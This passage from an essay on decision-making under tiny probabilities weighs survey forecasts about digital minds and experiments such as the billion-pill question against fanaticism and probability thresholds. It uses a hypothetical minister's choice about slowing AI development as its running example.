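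Digital populations are harder because they may break the independence assumption. Suppose the choice is between saving one human life and funding a project with a one-in-a-million chance of creating 10³⁰ digital minds, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that such minds matter. If the background has an interquartile range of 10¹⁴ lives regardless of these outcomes, the joint probability of 10⁻⁹ is far above the threshold, and the project dominates.

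But if digital minds matter here, they also matter in any distant civilisation that has them. The background could then have an interquartile range of 10⁴⁰ lives if digital minds matter, and 10¹⁴ if they don't. If both distributions have the same centre, the project raises the chance of reaching a total near that centre by about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, because 10³⁰ lives are a tiny fraction of the wider range. Saving one person raises that chance by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, mostly because of the more likely case in which digital minds don't matter. The project no longer dominates, although it is still worth 10²¹ lives in expectation.

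Acausal effects challenge this independence assumption more directly. Tarsney's proofs allow either causal or evidential probabilities, but they require the background value to be independent of the choice. If a company's decision to slow down is evidence about what distant companies do, an evidential decision theorist has to count part of the value of those distant worlds as a result of her choice, not as background. To do that, she needs to know how many similar agents exist and how strongly their choices correlate with hers, and nobody has a way to measure those correlations.

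## Surveys and choice experiments on improbable, high-stakes claims

The minister's credence of 0.001 in the digital-population view was invented. People who study digital minds might assign it a much higher credence, and the view would then not be improbable.

### How likely people think digital minds are

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. Eighteen worked on digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, and seven were professional forecasters. Another 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and four claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, which could be an AI system or a simulated brain. Participants had to count only minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

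The median participant thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% likely that someone will eventually create one. Only eight of the 66 who answered the question about eventual creation put the chance below 50%. The median estimates that a digital mind would be created by a given date were 20% for 2030, 40% for 2040 and 50% for 2050.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked a similar question in a survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025).

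| Group | Median probability at the time | Around 2030 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caviola and Saad's participants | 4.5% (2025) | 20% (2030) | 65% |
| AI researchers | 1% (2024) | 25% (2034) | 70% |
| US adults | 5% (2024) | 30% (2034) | 60% |

Even the lowest figure in the table, 1%, is ten times the minister's invented credence and a hundred times Buffon's threshold.

The medians hide a lot of disagreement. For 2040, the median estimate was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI experts, 35% among the academics and 15% among the seven forecasters. The median AI researcher in the larger survey gave a 10% chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience, but the average was 29% because some researchers were far more sceptical.

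Caviola and Saad's sample may also be skewed towards people who take digital minds seriously. Most participants who described their affiliations had some connection to communities such as effective altruism and LessWrong, where many people hold that view. The AI research and policy experts guessed on average that their own group's median estimate for 2040 would be 32%, but it was 50%. They may have been thinking of a more sceptical field than the people who took part.

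The broader sample's similar medians suggest that selection does not fully explain the estimates. But Dreksler and colleagues asked about any AI system with subjective experience, however faint, while Caviola and Saad required a capacity for welfare comparable to a human's. A similar probability on the stricter question is a bolder forecast, although that question also included simulated brains, which narrows the difference somewhat.

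Surveys from 2026 ask what people believe, without asking for dates. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that in one by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, mainly about consciousness in infants, 6% of respondents said that some current AI systems are conscious and 39% said that some future ones will be. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), about 3% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards consciousness in current systems. The samples differ too much to show a trend. These percentages also can't be read as probabilities, since someone who thinks conscious AI is 40% likely might well leave the box unticked.

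The survey in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the high medians. About half of both the public and the people working with AI and language technology strongly rejected the idea that AI models are, or will become, capable of thought or consciousness. Few people who strongly reject that idea would give it a probability of 70%. Either the wording of the questions greatly affects the answers or these respondents differ from the researchers surveyed in 2024. The minister could reasonably choose a probability well below the expert medians, but these surveys do not seem to support one as low as one in a million.

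### How many there might be, and how well they might live

Caviola and Saad also asked how quickly digital minds would multiply. Participants were asked to assume that the first would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long it would take for all digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a given number of humans. The averages exclude people who answered "never".

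| Humans with the same total capacity | Median estimate | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

A trillion is more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. Someone who gave the median answer to every question, and who expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system, would put the chance of reaching that level by 2050 at about one in five (a 40% chance of a digital mind by 2040, multiplied by a 50% chance of such fast growth). The average growth times are much longer than the medians because a few participants expected growth to take centuries. Some pointed to limits on energy and computing power, and others to governments that might ban or ration such minds.

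These forecasts concern capacity for welfare, and a being with a large capacity can still have a terrible life. On a seven-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, the median expectation for digital minds' overall welfare was 5, one point above neutral, but a fifth of those who answered expected it to be negative. Optimists thought developers might design systems to enjoy their work, while pessimists worried about painful training and owners who treat digital minds as tools.

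The survey can't establish that digital minds would matter morally, because its definition of welfare capacity already assumed this by referring to benefits and harms that are "inherently morally significant".

### What people think should follow

Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answers were 65% among researchers and 67% among the public, compared with the one-in-1,000 threshold that Sebo and Long used. Both groups were split on whether to protect such systems' welfare for the systems' own sake. Support was much weaker than for protecting animals, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

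People who expect digital minds generally do not want to hurry their arrival. Caviola and Saad's participants leaned slightly towards thinking that a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good. Among US adults, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience and 31% disagreed. Only 17% of AI researchers agreed, but someone can oppose a permanent ban without wanting vast numbers of digital minds as soon as possible.

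The digital-population view depends on that further step, and neither survey measured how many people accept it. The minister could therefore think digital minds are 50% likely by 2050 and still give the view a credence of 0.001. The forecasts mainly count against dismissing digital minds as a remote possibility.

### No comparable figures for acausal effects

None of these surveys gives a probability for acausal effects. Caviola and Saad told participants to leave out digital minds created by other civilisations or by anyone simulating our universe, partly because such hypotheses could have greatly changed the estimates.

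Writing one survey question that covered acausal views would be difficult. A poll could measure philosophers' credence in evidential decision theory, but not the number of similar distant agents or the strength of the correlations. The minister therefore has no outside check on whether her credence in an acausal view should be 0.1 or 10⁻⁹.

### A billion pills

Other evidence concerns how people choose when a probability really is tiny. In *Valuing life*, Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011) describe an experiment that began in February 1998 with an email to members of a French economics research centre. The email asked them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of which was lethal. Anyone who swallowed a pill and survived would receive about €152,000, tax-free. Of the 64 people who replied, 33 said they would not take a pill.

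Buffon's 56-year-old faced a one-in-a-billion risk of death in less than a second of an ordinary day. For someone who values their own life at $5.5 million, a figure US regulators have used, avoiding that risk is worth about half a cent. If those who refused were maximising expected value, they must have valued their lives at more than €152 trillion each, about seven times what the world produced that year.

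The centre repeated the question in 2009, and 77 of 120 people refused. Fifty-seven of the 120 had also answered in 1998, and 15 of those had changed their minds, 12 of them from yes to no. Nine of the 15 had had children since 1998. One person who switched from no to yes said they took much bigger risks in everyday life without such a high reward.

Ignorance of probability is unlikely to explain the refusals, since 84% of the 1998 group had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. Chanel and Chichilnisky suggest that people who refused focused on the frightening outcome and disregarded how unlikely it was. But the choice was hypothetical, and the subjects were colleagues at one institute.

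Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, go further and state that some subjects would refuse the pill whatever the probability of death. Nobody who maximises expected utility could do that, because as the probability of death approaches zero, the expected utility of taking the pill approaches the utility of being alive and richer, which exceeds the utility of being alive without the money. Strong risk aversion can explain a refusal at one in a billion, but not at every probability. Under one of the paper's utility curves, a person who values their life at $2 million would refuse at one in a billion and accept at one in ten trillion.

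The experiment is weak evidence for the stronger claim, because Chanel and Chichilnisky describe a question with only one probability. Someone who refused might have accepted a pill from a pile a thousand times larger. Three people also said the sum was too small, which suggests they would have accepted some risk for more money.

If anyone does refuse at every probability, their view is more extreme than fanaticism about harms. A fanatic needs a larger harm to justify refusing as the probability shrinks, but here the harm is always one death.

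To allow for such refusals, Chichilnisky proposes adding a separate weight for extreme outcomes that doesn't shrink with their probability. In Blasco and Chichilnisky's example, a life is worth $3 million and the reward is $220,000. Someone who puts more than about 7% of the total weight on the worst outcome will never take the pill, however large the pile.

This works only because the example treats refusing as perfectly safe. A person who refuses may still die that afternoon, so death is the worst outcome either way, and giving extra weight to the worst outcome no longer favours refusing. Likewise, if both a slowdown and full speed leave some chance of extinction, the minister can't choose between them by giving extra weight to the worst case.

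### Telling small probabilities apart

The pill experiment can't separate fear of death from difficulty with the number one billion. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009) tried to do so in an earlier study, *The influence of fear in decisions*. Fifty students imagined that kidnappers would lock them in a room with nothing to do. Their choices between gambles on stays of different lengths showed how bad they found each stay and how they weighted probabilities. The experimenters then asked what probability of a 40-year stay would make a gamble exactly as bad as a guaranteed shorter stay.

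Every student's choices fit a version of expected utility theory that allows for personal weighting of probabilities until the 40-year stay was introduced. After that, the choices of 52% of the students no longer fit. An ordinary tendency to exaggerate small probabilities doesn't explain the change, because the experimenters had already measured how each student weighted probabilities. The result suggests that a catastrophic outcome can alter how people choose, though again nobody faced a real risk.

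People also have trouble with small risks that are less frightening. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) reports that in many surveys, the amount people would pay for a lower risk of death or illness depends too little on the size of the reduction. In an invented example, someone would pay £50 to lower their risk of death by one in 10,000 and the same amount to lower it by one in a million. The first answer values a life at £500,000 and the second at £50 million. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues suggest that the reductions may be too small to mean much to respondents.

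Small-probability discounting is hard to apply in practice because people who can't tell one in 10,000 from one in a million will often put a risk on the wrong side of a threshold. People also don't seem to have a single threshold of their own. Neugebauer's experiment suggested that people ignore tiny chances of a large payoff, but many of the economists Chanel and Chichilnisky surveyed let a one-in-a-billion chance of death determine their choice.

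Wilkinson defends fanaticism with evidence that people judge small probabilities poorly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a far smaller chance. If intuitions about small probabilities are this crude, the feeling that a long shot must be worse than a safe bet deserves little trust. But the same findings weaken the intuitive case for Minimal Tradeoffs, because judging that principle means comparing a prize at one tiny probability with a bigger prize at a slightly smaller one.

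None of these experiments tests fanaticism directly. In the pill experiment, subjects weigh money against their own lives, and the kidnapping study involves only personal losses. A direct test would offer a choice between, say, saving ten strangers for certain and progressively smaller chances of saving more people. Many people would probably accept each of the devil's early swaps and still reject the final ticket in favour of a guaranteed year. Such a result would confirm that the intuitions conflict, but it wouldn't show which of them is mistaken.

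### When the probability isn't small

Suppose the minister accepts the one-in-five chance that by 2050 digital minds will have as much capacity for welfare as a trillion people. Their expected capacity is then equal to that of 200 billion people. If she has a credence of 0.1 in the view that their welfare counts as much as ours, the figure falls to 20 billion, which is still more than twice the number of people alive today. The calculation does not depend on settling other galaxies or on simulations, and neither of the two probabilities in it is below 10%. Their joint probability, 0.02, is 200 times Buffon's threshold.

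Her influence on the outcome could still be small, but a government that regulates leading AI companies may have a substantial chance of affecting how they treat such systems. Concern for digital minds could then dominate her decision by swamping, and a probability threshold would not prevent this because the relevant probabilities would not be small enough to exclude.

If she gives the digital-population view enough credence, the slowdown fails even when each view's score is capped. Suppose she raises that credence from 0.001 to 0.2 and scales down her credence in the other two views in proportion. With scores capped at 100, the slowdown's score falls from about 14 to about −9, so it no longer passes, while the grant scores about +19. The weighted median still favours the slowdown, but using it now means overriding a view that she thinks has a one-in-five chance of being right.
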